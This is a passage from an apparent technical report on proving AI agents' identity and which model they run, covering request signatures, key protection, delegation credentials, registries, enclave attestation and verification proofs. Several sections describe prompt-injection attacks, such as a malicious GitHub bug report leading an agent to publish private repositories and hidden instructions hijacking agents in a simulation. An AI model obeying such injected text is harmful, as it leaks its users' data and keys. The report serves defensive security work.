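A nonce is useful only if the site stores it. If a site received 10 million signed requests a day, each valid for 24 hours, it would have to store 10 million nonces at any time. At 64 bytes each, the size that Meunier and Major suggested in the August version of their draft, that is 640 megabytes. If signatures lasted one minute, which Cloudflare's instructions describe as often sufficient, the site would need to store only about 7,000. Even 640 megabytes is easy to store. It is harder to make all of the site's servers share one record, so that an intruder can't send a copied request to a server that hasn't seen the original. In the August version, Meunier and Major still asked agents to include a nonce. In the September version, they removed that line and left nonces to the general standard for signed web messages.

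Using a new signature for each request also adds a little traffic. Web connections can compress a repeated header, so an agent that reuses one signature sends it in full only once per connection, but it has to send every new signature in full. Meunier and Major don't think the saving justifies signing less.

*ChatGPT agent's user-agent* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a request that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent made to Willison's website. OpenAI had signed the site's name, the method, the path and its own key address, added a nonce, and set the signature to expire after an hour. The request had no body, so anyone who copied its headers could have fetched the same page during that hour, perhaps with a different query, unless the site kept track of nonces. The user agent line named an ordinary Chrome browser, so a site that checked only that line would have mistaken the agent for a person.

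### Why the web address is the identifier

Companies need to replace their keys from time to time. If the utility recognised the company by its key, it would no longer recognise the company after a key change. Web Bot Auth therefore identifies the company by the address of its key directory. The company adds the new key to the directory, signs with it for a while, and then removes the old one. The utility sees requests from company.example throughout. OpenAI seems to rotate keys this way. In a copy of its directory published by the security company Castle, the key that signed the request to Willison's site was due to expire four days later.

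If someone steals a company's key, the company can remove it from its key directory. But sites keep copies of the directory, for a day in the draft's example, and will accept the stolen key until their copy expires. Web Bot Auth has no way to warn them sooner, so the company has good reason to protect its private key. Sites should keep their saved keys when a directory is temporarily unreachable. Otherwise, a fault at the company's website would make its agents unrecognisable everywhere.

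A site's software must look up the address and the key together. Suppose the utility's software looks up saved keys by key identifier alone. An intruder can then pose as the company as follows:

1. It creates a key pair and publishes the public key at intruder.example.
2. It sends the utility a signed request from that address, and the utility's software fetches the key and saves it.
3. It signs a second request with the same key, but gives company.example as the address.
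4. The software finds the key among its saved ones, confirms the signature, and records a request from company.example.

The company can't notice or stop this, because nobody ever visits its directory. If the software saves each key with the address it came from, the fourth step fails, because the software has no record of company.example publishing that key.

An intruder can also copy the company's public key to its own website. It can't sign requests with the copy, but it might try to register the key with a verifier as its own. Cloudflare therefore asks operators to sign the directory with the private key for each public key it lists, which an intruder doesn't have.

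### What a valid signature proves

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at the address signed the covered parts of the request. They say it doesn't show who runs the agent, or whether the agent means well and has permission for what it asks. They leave those judgements to the site.

The doubt about the operator matters in practice because many people use agents that run on another company's systems. Amazon's AgentCore Browser, for instance, lets customers run agents in a web browser on Amazon's machines. AWS's *Reducing CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth* explains that the signature confirms that a request comes from this service. Any of the service's customers could have sent it. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the operator but notes that end users can control the agent. An intruder who persuaded ChatGPT to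 fill in the utility's form would send a report with a genuine OpenAI signature. The officer could correctly conclude that the request came through OpenAI's systems, but not that OpenAI had found a flaw.

If a consultancy's agent signs a request and passes it to a rented browser, the browser can add its own signature over the agent's, so the utility sees both addresses. The signatures still don't show whether the consultancy authorized the browser to act on its behalf, or whether an AI model took part. As Xu and Li observe, an ordinary script can also use an authenticated agent's identity.

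A lookalike domain is the easiest way for an intruder to deceive the officer. Suppose the real company signs as company.example. The intruder registers company-security.example, sets up encryption for the site, publishes a key there and signs its message. The utility's software connects securely to the address in the request, finds the key and verifies that the signature is valid and hasn't expired. Every check passes because the software compares the request only with the address it contains, and never checks whether that address belongs to the company the officer has in mind.

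The fake would fail if the utility already had a list of trusted addresses, since software compares addresses character by character. It works on people, and on software that accepts any address with a valid key. If the utility has never dealt with a company, it has to find the right address outside the message, such as in documentation on a website the officer already knows is the company's. An address's appearance is a poor guide, since Google's agents sign as agent.bot.goog, which looks less like Google than many fakes would.

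A separate IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish their agent's name, logo and contact details. The utility could then contact the operator, but the intruder could publish the same name and logo at the lookalike address, with its own contact details.

With Web Bot Auth, the utility can still check that today's message comes from the same address as last month's. This helps honest operators, who want sites to recognise them. Signatures are much less useful for keeping out dishonest ones, because an operator whose address the utility has blocked can register another for a few dollars.

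### Who signs and who checks in late 2026

OpenAI, Google and Amazon all sign some of their agents' requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes a browser that signs its requests as chatgpt.com. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which protect or host websites, check those signatures automatically for their customers. At launch, the browser can't log in to websites or make payments, which limits the harm someone could do by misusing it under OpenAI's signature.

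Google is more cautious. Its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, added to its documentation on 4 May 2026 (Google, *Changelog*, 2026), describes a trial in which Google signs only some of the requests from one of its agents. A site that rejected every unsigned request claiming to come from that agent would therefore turn away real ones. Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses as well.

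Amazon introduced request signing for its AgentCore Browser as a preview on 30 October 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)*, 2025). Signing is off by default. Cloudflare, HUMAN, Akamai and DataDome recognise the signatures, but AWS warns that site owners may still block or slow down a signed agent.

The companies don't all use the same version of the draft. The September version requires agents to put a label before the address in the Signature-Agent header, as in the request to the utility above. Cloudflare tells agents to use the older form, without a label, and warns that requests with one will fail. Google's documentation shows the label, so under Cloudflare's published rules a request in Google's form would fail, as would the request to the utility. Meunier and Major allow sites to accept both forms, which would solve the problem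 if Cloudflare did so.

Before Cloudflare treats an agent as verified, the operator also has to submit the address of its key directory through a form, a step the draft doesn't require. This enrolment can catch a lookalike if whoever handles the form looks closely at who is applying. It also means a new operator with a valid signature may still be unverified at every site behind Cloudflare.

Signing is voluntary, and *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of ways to recognise AI browsing agents, notes that some agents don't identify themselves. Meunier and Major caution that a site can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature, since the sender may be a person, an honest agent that hasn't adopted the draft or a disguised scraper. Site owners may still reject unsigned bots, and AWS lists accepting only signed ones among the policies a site can choose. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*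 (2025) foresees a web with two tiers, where identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. This would hurt people with good reasons to stay anonymous, unless sites also accept anonymous credentials. A utility that wants to hear about flaws would be mistaken to turn away unsigned reports, since a useful one may come from a researcher whose agent has no key.

### Agent cards and payment networks

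Agents also talk directly to other agents. In the Agent2Agent protocol, an agent publishes a card that describes its skills and how to reach it. The card's publisher can sign it to protect the description from tampering, but the signature doesn't show who sent a particular message, because anybody can copy a signed card and present it as their own. Agents therefore need a separate login, usually through OAuth, a system of temporary access tokens. Otsuka and colleagues report that the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, added support for a stricter version of OAuth in January 2026.

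Payment companies have more reason to check the operator in advance. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signed web requests much like those of Web Bot Auth, but the merchant checks them against the keys of agents that Visa has approved. A lookalike would therefore have to deceive Visa as well as the merchant. The drawback is that every operator has to enrol with Visa first, whereas Web Bot Auth is designed for parties with no earlier relationship.

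Akamai compares Web Bot Auth with Know Your Agent, a scheme that shares its name with Loosemore's briefing. It says Web Bot Auth proves where a request comes from, while Know Your Agent proves who is behind it and why the agent is acting. Knowing who is behind a request would be valuable to the utility, but a signature can't prove why the agent is acting, since an intruder can sign a false statement of purpose.

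## Protecting the keys and naming who answers for the agent

A valid signature shows that the signer had the private key, so it identifies the company only if nobody else can use that key. Keeping the key secret is hard inside an AI agent, because a language model takes in its instructions, its user's files and the web pages it visits as one stream of text. Anyone who can add text to that stream may be able to get the model to copy the key into a reply or a web form. Since added text could also override an instruction never to reveal the key, operators should keep the key out of everything the model can read.

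Many agents' keys are poorly protected. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reviews five incidents in which attackers stole or misused the credentials of coding agents and developers. In one from 2025, somebody posted a malicious bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. An agent read the report, then opened private repositories and published their contents. Its single access token covered everything its user could open. In another incident, altered versions of the programming package Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by using AI tools already installed there to search for secrets. Ganesan also cites a survey of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, in which 53 percent relied on fixed keys or personal tokens and only 8.5 percent used OAuth.

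### A signing service that can refuse

The operator can keep the key in a separate program or chip that signs requests for the agent without showing it the key. An intruder who hijacks the agent then can't steal the key, but can still make the agent ask for signatures. If the program or chip signs whatever it receives, this is almost as useful to the intruder as having the key for as long as the hijack lasts. The program or chip therefore has to check each request before signing.

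For a report to the water utility, it could refuse to sign unless:

- the request goes to the utility's reporting page and nowhere else
- the telephone number in the report belongs to the company
- the agent has sent fewer than, say, five reports that day.

The telephone rule would prevent the most damaging forgery, in which a report with a genuine signature leads the duty officer to an intruder. No rule of this kind can establish whether the reported flaw is real.

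The signing service also shouldn't rely on the agent to report where a request is going. An intruder could persuade an agent to connect to intruder.example while asking for a signature addressed to utility.example, and then forward the signed request to the utility. In Ganesan's design, the runtime (the software that launches the agent and manages its network connections) reads the site's name from the live connection, and the model can't change it.

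### Passwords, short-lived credentials and locked keys

| Credential | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived password, key or token | Quick to set up, and most services accept one | Anyone with a copy can use it from anywhere until somebody cancels it |
| Short-lived credential for a running program | A stolen copy soon expires, and the program needs no stored password | Every agent depends on the service that issues the credentials |
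| Key locked in hardware, with human approval for important actions | An intruder can't copy the key, and needs a person's consent to do the most harm | Needs suitable hardware, services that accept it and people who read what they approve |

NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* accepts that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get an agent working. But operators often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Some people give an agent their own password, which makes it impossible to tell from the service's records what the person did and what the agent did. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

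SPIFFE, an open standard for giving identities to running programs, avoids the need for a stored password. The agent's software starts with no secret and requests a credential from a local service. That service uses the operating system to identify which program made the request, checks the program against a list the operator has approved, and issues a credential that expires within minutes or hours. The software fetches a new one before the old one expires. This suits agents well because, as Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes, an agent may run for only minutes and act for several parties in one task. SPIFFE identifies the program, but attestation is needed to establish which model the program is running.

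Anyone who copies a short-lived token can use it until it expires, so NIST also recommends tying tokens to a key. With each request, the agent's software proves that it holds the matching private key without ever sending it, so a copied token is useless without the key.

### What a short lifetime saves

Suppose a service accepts two requests a second from an agent. If the agent's credential lasts 24 hours, a thief who copies it at the start of that period can make 2 × 86,400 = 172,800 requests. If it lasts five minutes, the thief can make 2 × 300 = 600, or 1/288 as many. In either case, a thief who copies it at a random moment in its lifetime can make half as many requests on average.

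A short lifetime protects much less against a thief who stays on the machine and collects each new credential as it arrives. A thief also doesn't need 600 requests when a single one can do the damage, such as by publishing a poisoned version of a program that thousands of companies install automatically. In such cases, limits on what the agent may do matter more than limits on how long a credential lasts.

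Short credential lifetimes make agents' access less reliable. If credentials lasted five minutes and the issuing service stopped, every agent would lose access within five minutes. The load is not hard for ordinary servers to handle, since an operator with 10,000 agents would have to issue 2.88 million credentials a day, or about 33 a second.

Revocation, which means cancelling a credential before it expires, can limit the damage from longer lifetimes, but only if the sites that accept the credential learn of the cancellation in time. If the company notices the theft after six hours and the utility checks a list of cancelled credentials once an hour, the thief may have seven hours, or 50,400 requests. Web Bot Auth can be even slower. If a site keeps its copy of the key directory for a day, a thief could make up to 172,800 more requests there after the company removed the stolen key. With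 five-minute credentials, the stolen copy would have expired long before anyone noticed, and the urgent task would be to stop the issuer from supplying more.

To revoke access quickly after a key is stolen, an operator needs a way to detect the theft, a separate credential for each agent and a channel that reaches every service concerned. Without separate credentials, it might have to lock out hundreds of legitimate agents to stop one. To detect theft, Ganesan proposes a counter that increases with every signature. If someone copies a key and uses it, either the copy or the original will eventually send a service a number no higher than the last one it received, and the service can then cancel the credential. For the channel, Ganesan relies on Shared Signals, a standard that lets one organisation notify others that it has withdrawn access.

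On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens, less than three weeks after its August post referred enterprises to a draft on the subject.

### Keys in hardware and a person's approval

The Agent Authenticator, which Ganesan published in November 2026, adapts passkeys, the key pairs that people use to log in to websites with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. A passkey's private key usually stays in secure hardware and works for only one site. The owner must also approve each login in one of these ways, which is impractical for an agent that works overnight. Ganesan replaces most of these approvals with a mandate, which a person signs in advance with their own passkey. The mandate states which services the agent may use, which actions it may take, which actions need fresh approval, and when the mandate expires.

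An engineer at the AI company might give an agent a mandate to repair an open-source program, with approval needed to publish the result. When the repair is ready, the process would be as follows:

1. The agent asks to publish it.
2. The runtime supplies the name of the site from the live connection.
3. The authenticator, a program the agent can't read or alter, checks the request against the mandate and finds that publishing needs approval.
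4. It sends a summary to the engineer's phone. The engineer approves with a passkey, which signs a hash of the details of this one request.
5. The authenticator signs with the key it keeps for that site. The site checks both signatures, the mandate and the counter, and then issues a short-lived token.

An intruder can't reuse the approval for a different action, and malware on the engineer's laptop can't copy the key. But someone with administrator rights could trick the authenticator into using the key, because most desktop operating systems can't prove which program requested a signature. A hijacked agent can still misuse anything the mandate lets it do without approval.

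Nobody has yet tested any of this in practice. Ganesan has not built a full version and reports no measurements of speed, ease of use or security. Ganesan judges, from published accounts, that the design would have blocked three of the five incidents and contained the other two. That is plausible for the Nx theft, because there would have been no credentials on disk to steal, but it is the designer's own assessment.

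The approvals may be the weakest part. If one percent of requests needed approval, an agent making two requests a second would interrupt the engineer 72 times an hour. NIST warns that people who are prompted constantly learn to click "allow" without reading, and that attackers already exploit this by sending login requests until the victim gives in. Asking only before rare and serious actions should help. Having a person approve a plan for the whole task might also help, and NIST says AI companies are working on this.

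The design also assumes that the person already has an account at the service, because registration links the agent's key to that account. So it would suit a site the company uses every day better than a utility the company has never contacted.

### Recording who gave the agent its task

A key shows which agent is asking, but the verifier may also want to know who sent it and what it may do. A delegation credential can carry both. The company might sign this one for its testing agent:

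| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Acting for | company.example |
| Agent | Number 4417, with a hash of its public key |
| Task | Test version 3.2 of the pump software on the company's own copy |
| Limits | No live systems, and at most $3,000 of computing |
| Expires | 6 p.m. on 1 December 2026 |
| May hire other agents | Yes, for testing only |

The credential lets the utility check that the company accepts responsibility for agent 4417 and that the task did not include touching live pumps. A company can pass on only the authority it has, so if the agent needed access to the utility's systems, the utility would have to provide the first signature in the chain.

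When agent 4417 hires a second agent, it should pass on less authority than it has. Under Ganesan's rule, the second agent's mandate may include only services and actions that the first agent's mandate includes, and it may not expire later, so each agent in the chain can do no more than the one before it.

Agent A may call agent B, which then calls a service. According to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, an article on the website of the access-control company Permit.io, the service often sees B's credential but not the limits that the original user set for A. If B has broad access of its own, the service may let it do something A was forbidden to do. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification in development, as one way to carry those limits along the whole chain of calls.

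Even a complete chain can permit too much. For example, Agent 4417 could hire five agents and give each a $3,000 limit. Each credential is within the original limit, but together they allow $15,000 of spending, so somebody has to keep a running total. The limits also don't determine how an agent interprets its task. An agent asked to "test the pump software" may read a misleading document and test the wrong thing while staying within every limit.

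It is also harder to say who answers for the work if the second agent belongs to another company. The identity company SpruceID proposed in comments to NIST giving every working agent an identifier tied to its owner and to a delegation chain that ends with a responsible legal person. An investigator could then name the companies involved, though they might still dispute which of them should pay.

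### NIST's work in 2026

Booth and colleagues' February concept paper consists largely of questions. They ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, whether to tie it to particular hardware, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. They are considering standards including OAuth and SPIFFE, and plan to end with a practice guide based on working examples. Later stages of the project could also cover agents that deal with the public.

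The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The August post, which drew on these responses, focuses on bad habits: shared passwords, long-lived keys, broad access, agents that run under a person's own account, and too many requests for approval. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October and covers principles for designing such systems.

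PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported in August that the US government had no unified way to establish the identity of AI agents across agencies, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa.

### What required identity stopped in a simulation

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, measured how much identity checks help when agents from different organisations work together. They simulated eight organisations, each with five agents for jobs such as admissions, financial aid and student records, and attacked two of the organisations. They tried most attacks 75 times, using five wordings on each of five language models and running each combination three times. A panel of five models judged whether each attempt had failed.

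They then added four checks one at a time. The identity check requires every request to carry a signature from the agent's key. The other three check the certificate that links the key to an organisation; the model, tools and instructions the agent is running; and the agent's permission for each use of a database. The table gives the percentage of attempts stopped for the 11 attacks they ran at every stage.

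| Attack | No defences | Identity only | All four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials asks for a student's grades | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Impersonator presents a certificate from an unrecognised issuer | 53 | 56 | 100 |
| Compromised partner sends harmful content | 37 | 37 | 100 |
| Someone secretly replaces the model | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Someone replaces a tool with a poisoned copy | 79 | 77 | 100 |
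| Someone resubmits an approval already used | 15 | 13 | 75 |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15 | 19 | 71 |
| Attacker tells an agent to take another office's data | 44 | 61 | 67 |
| Notes contain hidden instructions | 51 | 53 | 52 |
| One request combines private data from two offices | 31 | 21 | 32 |
| Staff member asks for a bulk export | 96 | 87 | 81 |
| Average | 40 | 48 | 80 |

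The identity check stopped every outsider because it rejects any request without a key before a model sees it, so the 100 percent figure mainly confirms that the software worked. The 20 percent figure is more informative because it shows how rarely the models turned the outsider away on their own.

Checking identity alone made no clear difference to the other ten attacks. Nguyen and Husain treat unexplained swings of 10 to 25 points as noise, and the apparent gain against the attacker who wanted another office's data falls within that range. Most of these attacks came through agents with valid keys, and checking keys doesn't stop a hijacked agent whose key is valid. Hidden instructions got through about half the time even with all four checks running.

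Nguyen and Husain call the second attack "stolen certificate", but the impersonator's certificate came from an issuer the organisations didn't recognise. A thief with a genuine private key and certificate would have passed both checks. The researchers acknowledge that their system can't detect a stolen key by itself, and didn't measure how long recovery takes.

The simulation also checked identity only when a request first entered the system. When one organisation's agent passed the request to another's, the simulation checked only whether the second organisation had cut off the first, though it still checked permissions for every use of a database. A real system would need to check the signature and certificate again at each handoff, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

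The five models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are much weaker than the agents of late 2026, so the figures that depend on a model's own refusals may be out of date. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, and the agents completed ordinary tasks about as often with them (92 percent) as without them (91 percent).

### Registries and the agents that stay out of them

A registry could help a verifier who has an agent's identifier but doesn't know whom to call. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al.) describes three people with that kind of problem: a user who can't check whether a system has a safety certificate, an investigator who doesn't know whom to investigate after an incident, and someone who needs a malfunctioning system shut down but can't find its operator. The paper proposes identifiers that would let people dealing with an instance of a system look up information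 about it. An aircraft's identifier similarly picks out one Boeing 747 and leads to information about others of the same type. If one instance of an agent turned out to be faulty, people using other instances of it could be warned.

Chan and co-authors thought identifiers were most worthwhile where an AI system could have a large effect on the world, for example by making payments or contacting people. The message to the utility fits that description. Registries are also useful to companies for tracking their own agents. Enterprise Security Tech reports that official guidance urges organisations to keep a trusted list of every active agent, partly to find "orphaned agents" that still have access though their owners have lost track of them.

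A public registry would be much cheaper to run if it listed only operators and each operator kept its own records of agent instances. If the registry listed every instance, an operator whose 10,000 agents each started a new one every five minutes would add 2.88 million entries a day. An investigator could request an operator's records after an incident, but would depend on the operator to keep them honestly.

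This arrangement would also be better for privacy, because a public list of instances could show who uses agents and when. Identity systems can reveal such information even without a public list. Nguyen and Husain warn that certificates and logs may expose relationships between organisations. Ganesan warns that several services could use hardware attestations to recognise the same machine.

The most serious objection is that the agents a utility fears most won't register. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on a private computer and ignore the registry. Registration could still help by making unregistered agents more suspicious, but only once it is common. Suppose a message is equally likely to come from an honest agent or an intruder, and no intruders register. If 90 percent of honest agents register, an unregistered sender has about a 9 percent chance of being honest. If only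 20 percent do, the chance is 44 percent, so the officer learns very little from the lack of registration.

Some intruders would register through a company set up for the purpose. The registry could investigate every applicant to keep them out, but the two-person consultancy would also have to pay the fees that fund those investigations.

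## Proving which model is running

An operator can run whatever model it likes, even after a registry has investigated it thoroughly. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways an operator could save money while claiming to run a well-known model, such as running a smaller model, storing the weights less precisely, dropping part of the customer's text or reusing an old answer to a similar question. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a routing service between the customer and the developer could also swap the model. A customer who sees only the answer would struggle to notice any of these changes.

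The high confirmation rate for Claude models' findings gives the water utility a good reason to read a report at once, but only if a Claude model really found the flaw.

An operator can offer two kinds of evidence about which model is running. With hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software and weights on a machine, which takes little computing. A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip, but producing one takes far more computing than producing the model's answer.

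### Measuring the software as it starts

On an ordinary computer, whoever controls the operating system can inspect and change any program. A secure enclave is part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that the hardware keeps the enclave's memory out of reach of the operating system and disables debugging tools. On recent Intel and AMD server processors, an enclave can hold a whole virtual machine, including its operating system.

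Attestation works as follows:

1. The operator starts the enclave, and the hardware calculates a hash of the software in it. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
2. The verifier sends a new nonce.
3. The hardware signs the measurement and the nonce together. The chip maker has certified the signing key as belonging to a genuine chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is its own, and compares the measurement with a published value for the software it expects.

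Without the nonce, an operator could collect an attestation from a properly configured machine, load different software, and go on presenting the old attestation.

The published value is useful only if somebody can connect it to software they can inspect. *Remote Attestation*, by the AI company Cohere, describes how the company does this for its encrypted hosting service. Cohere publishes the source code and builds it reproducibly, so anyone who compiles the code should get identical files and therefore the same measurement.

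Most of a language model's arithmetic happens on separate AI chips, so a measurement from the main processor isn't enough. Recent NVIDIA chips such as the H100 have a protected mode and can sign their own attestations. Cohere checks both chips, including whether the AI chip started in protected mode with debugging off.

### Checking the weights as they load

The weights are usually stored on disk, and the enclave's software reads them only after the hardware has taken its measurement. An operator could therefore start exactly the published software and then give it a different model.

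Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in enclaves, closes this gap with a tool called Modelwrap. The hardware measures the enclave's start-up settings, which include one hash that covers all the weights. Standard Linux software in the enclave then checks every disk read against that hash.

A signature on the model file would be simpler, but someone who controlled the disk could change the file after the enclave had checked it. Modelwrap uses a hash tree, which lets Linux check each small piece at the moment it reads it. The tool divides the file into blocks of 4 KB (4,096 bytes) and hashes each one. A hash takes up 32 bytes, so 128 of them fit in a new 4 KB block. The tool then hashes those new blocks, and continues until only one is left. For a model of 140 GB, the numbers are:

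| Level | Number of 4 KB blocks |
|---|---|
| Weights | 34,179,688 |
| First level of hashes | 267,029 |
| Second level | 2,087 |
| Third level | 17 |
| Fourth level | 1 |

The hash of the last block is the root hash, which is the value in the start-up settings. The four levels of hashes take up 269,134 blocks, or about 1.1 GB. They add 0.8 percent to the model's size, matching Tinfoil's measurement.

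When the model server reads a block of weights, Linux hashes it and compares the result with the hash stored in the first level. It then checks that first-level block against the second level, and so on up to the root, making five comparisons in all. If someone changes a single bit of the weights, the server gets an error instead of the altered block. To avoid the error, they would have to change a block at every level and then the root hash, which the hardware has already measured.

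Tinfoil needed 5 seconds to package a 549 MB model, just over 4 minutes for GPT-OSS-120B (183 GB), and 13 minutes 25 seconds for Kimi K2 (554 GB). The operator packages each version of a model once. On a fast disk, the checks made loading take about 80 percent longer, though a newer version of Linux should reduce the delay.

Once the weights are loaded into the AI chip's memory, the model runs at full speed because the server no longer reads them from disk. The disk checks can't detect later changes, so the weights' safety then depends on the enclave and the chip's protected mode.

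### Checking secret weights

Anyone can check a public model by downloading it, running Modelwrap and comparing root hashes. A company with secret weights can publish the root hash alone, since nobody can work out the weights from it. If its agent's attestation contains the same root hash in December as in March, the model file is bit-for-bit identical. The company can also encrypt the disk and release the key only to an enclave that passes attestation. A host such as Tinfoil can then run the model without seeing the weights.

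An unchanged hash doesn't show that the model is the one the company advertises, because the company could have published the hash of a cheap model under its best model's name from the start. An auditor with access to the weights could rule this out by testing the model, calculating the root hash and signing a statement that links the hash to the test results. Even then, two products built on the same weights may have different safeguards.

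### Tying one answer to the model

An attestation describes a machine but doesn't show that the text the utility received came from that machine. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes that the enclave sign a receipt, typically smaller than a kilobyte, for each answer. The enclave creates a key pair for signing receipts and puts the public key in the attestation that the hardware signs. A verifier who trusts the measured software can then trust receipts signed with the matching private key.

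The utility can check some parts of a receipt against other evidence, but has to take the rest on trust.

| Part of the receipt | What the utility can compare it with |
|---|---|
| Hash of the model | The value that the developer published |
| Hash of the answer | The text that the utility received |
| Hash of the request | The request itself, if the operator discloses it |
| Hash of the attestation, and the measurements | The attestation itself |
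| Nonce | The number that the utility sent |
| Time, model name and version | Nothing, since the enclave's software supplies them |

The agent wrote its report before it contacted the utility, so the first receipt can't contain the utility's nonce. The utility could reply with a nonce and ask the agent to have the model write the report again. An investigator who reads the second receipt a year later can't tell when the model ran, because only the utility knows that the nonce was new.

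The hashes of the request and the answer don't prove that the model produced that answer to that request, because the verifier has to trust that the measured software hashed the right data. The draft also covers only the main processor, so the utility would need a separate attestation from the AI chip.

A more serious weakness is that a receipt covers only one request to a model. An agent may make hundreds of requests and run several programs before it reports a flaw, and the last request may only tidy the wording. An intruder could even get a valid receipt for a false report by asking the genuine model to repeat it word for word. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), another draft, warns that anyone with access to such a service can get signed answers to requests they choose. The utility could detect the trick by asking to see the full request, but an honest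 operator might have good reasons to keep it private.

Neither draft is a finished standard. Sharif's expired in October 2026, and Tsyrulnikov's will expire on 6 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

### Attesting how a developer made and tested a model

A hash identifies a model without revealing how the developer made it. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that attests whole operations, including training, fine-tuning, testing and answering questions. An enclave performs the operation, hashes its inputs and outputs, and includes the hashes in the signed attestation. For a test, the attestation links the model, the questions and the score, so the method could support attested safety tests.

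Training data was harder to hash, because a large dataset may not fit in the enclave's memory and training software reads the records in random order. Hashing the records in the order they are read would give a different result each time. The system instead hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, multiplies the hashes, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime number. The result is the same whatever order the records are read in, but it changes if a record is replaced or moved to another position in the dataset.

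The prototype ran on a server with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100. These are the times for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (individual weights), with the data on disk where the task used a dataset:

| Operation | Without attestation | With attestation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single question | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| A conversation of 50 questions | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |
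| Standard knowledge test | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Compressing the weights | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 5% |
| Fine-tuning | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |

Nearly all of the extra time for a single question went on hashing. Most of that was hashing the 15 GB model, which took 27 seconds. The hardware produced its attestations in less than a second. An operator that hashed the model once and then answered many questions would add very little time to each answer. The comparison runs also took place inside an enclave, so the table doesn't include any slowdown from the enclave itself.

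Chantasantitam and colleagues also used a program for analysing security protocols to prove that an attacker in control of the host machine couldn't forge or replay an attestation. Their proof assumes that the chips work correctly and nobody physically tampers with them. The largest model they attested fits on one AI chip. They leave training on several machines to future work.

### When hardware attestation fails

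The utility has to trust that the chip maker designed the chip properly, has kept its signing keys secret, and would never certify a fake. Song adds that this approach works only on certain chips, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on enclaves, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that require physical access to the server. TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from recent Intel and AMD systems. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers said some keys came from "fully updated machines in trusted status". Someone with such a key can sign a false measurement that passes every check. The researchers also used extracted keys to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running AI software without an enclave. SecurityWeek reported that the equipment cost under $1,000, and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure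 Enclaves* (2025) reported that the attack takes three minutes.

OffSeq's *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack Extracts Secrets from Intel and AMD* reports that Intel and AMD published advisories, but neither company expects its enclaves to withstand physical attacks of this kind. The researchers recommended software changes to reduce the risk, though these may be expensive. OffSeq knew of no use of the attack outside research. A verifier should still refuse machines that lack the latest updates, but that rule would not have excluded the fully updated machines whose keys the attack extracted.

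The utility should therefore find out who has physical access to the server. A company that keeps its agents' machines in its own building has the access it would need to forge its own attestations. The evidence is stronger if the machines are in the data centre of a cloud company that has no stake in the claim.

A genuine attestation can also come from the wrong machine. Suppose an intruder runs a cheap model on one computer and rents an enclave that runs the advertised model. When the utility sends a nonce, the intruder forwards it to the enclave and passes the signed attestation back. The signature, nonce and measurement are all correct, but the intruder's own computer answers the utility's questions.

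Cohere prevents this by tying the connection to the attestation. The enclave creates an encryption key pair, keeps the private key inside, and includes the public key in the attestation that the hardware signs. The customer's software encrypts each request with that public key, so the intruder's computer can forward the request but can't read it.

As Tsyrulnikov notes, a correctly attested model with the right hash may still give harmful or incorrect answers. An attestation also can't show what happens to an agent later. If a web page hijacks the agent with hidden instructions, the measurement stays the same.

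### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model with a published commitment produced a given answer to a given request. The verifier doesn't need to trust a chip maker, see the weights or repeat the calculation.

Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and it is much quicker to check a multiplication than to do it. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C for these matrices:

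```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

The verifier chooses two random numbers, say 1 and 10, and writes them as a column.

- Multiplying B by the column gives 65 and 87. Multiplying A by that result gives 239 and 543.
- Multiplying C by the original column also gives 239 and 543, so the claim passes.

If the provider had changed the 22 to 23, the last calculation would have given 249 instead of 239. Multiplying two 5,000-by-5,000 matrices by the usual method takes 125 billion multiplications of single numbers, while the check takes 75 million. Proof systems use related random checks on committed values, so the verifier doesn't need the matrices.

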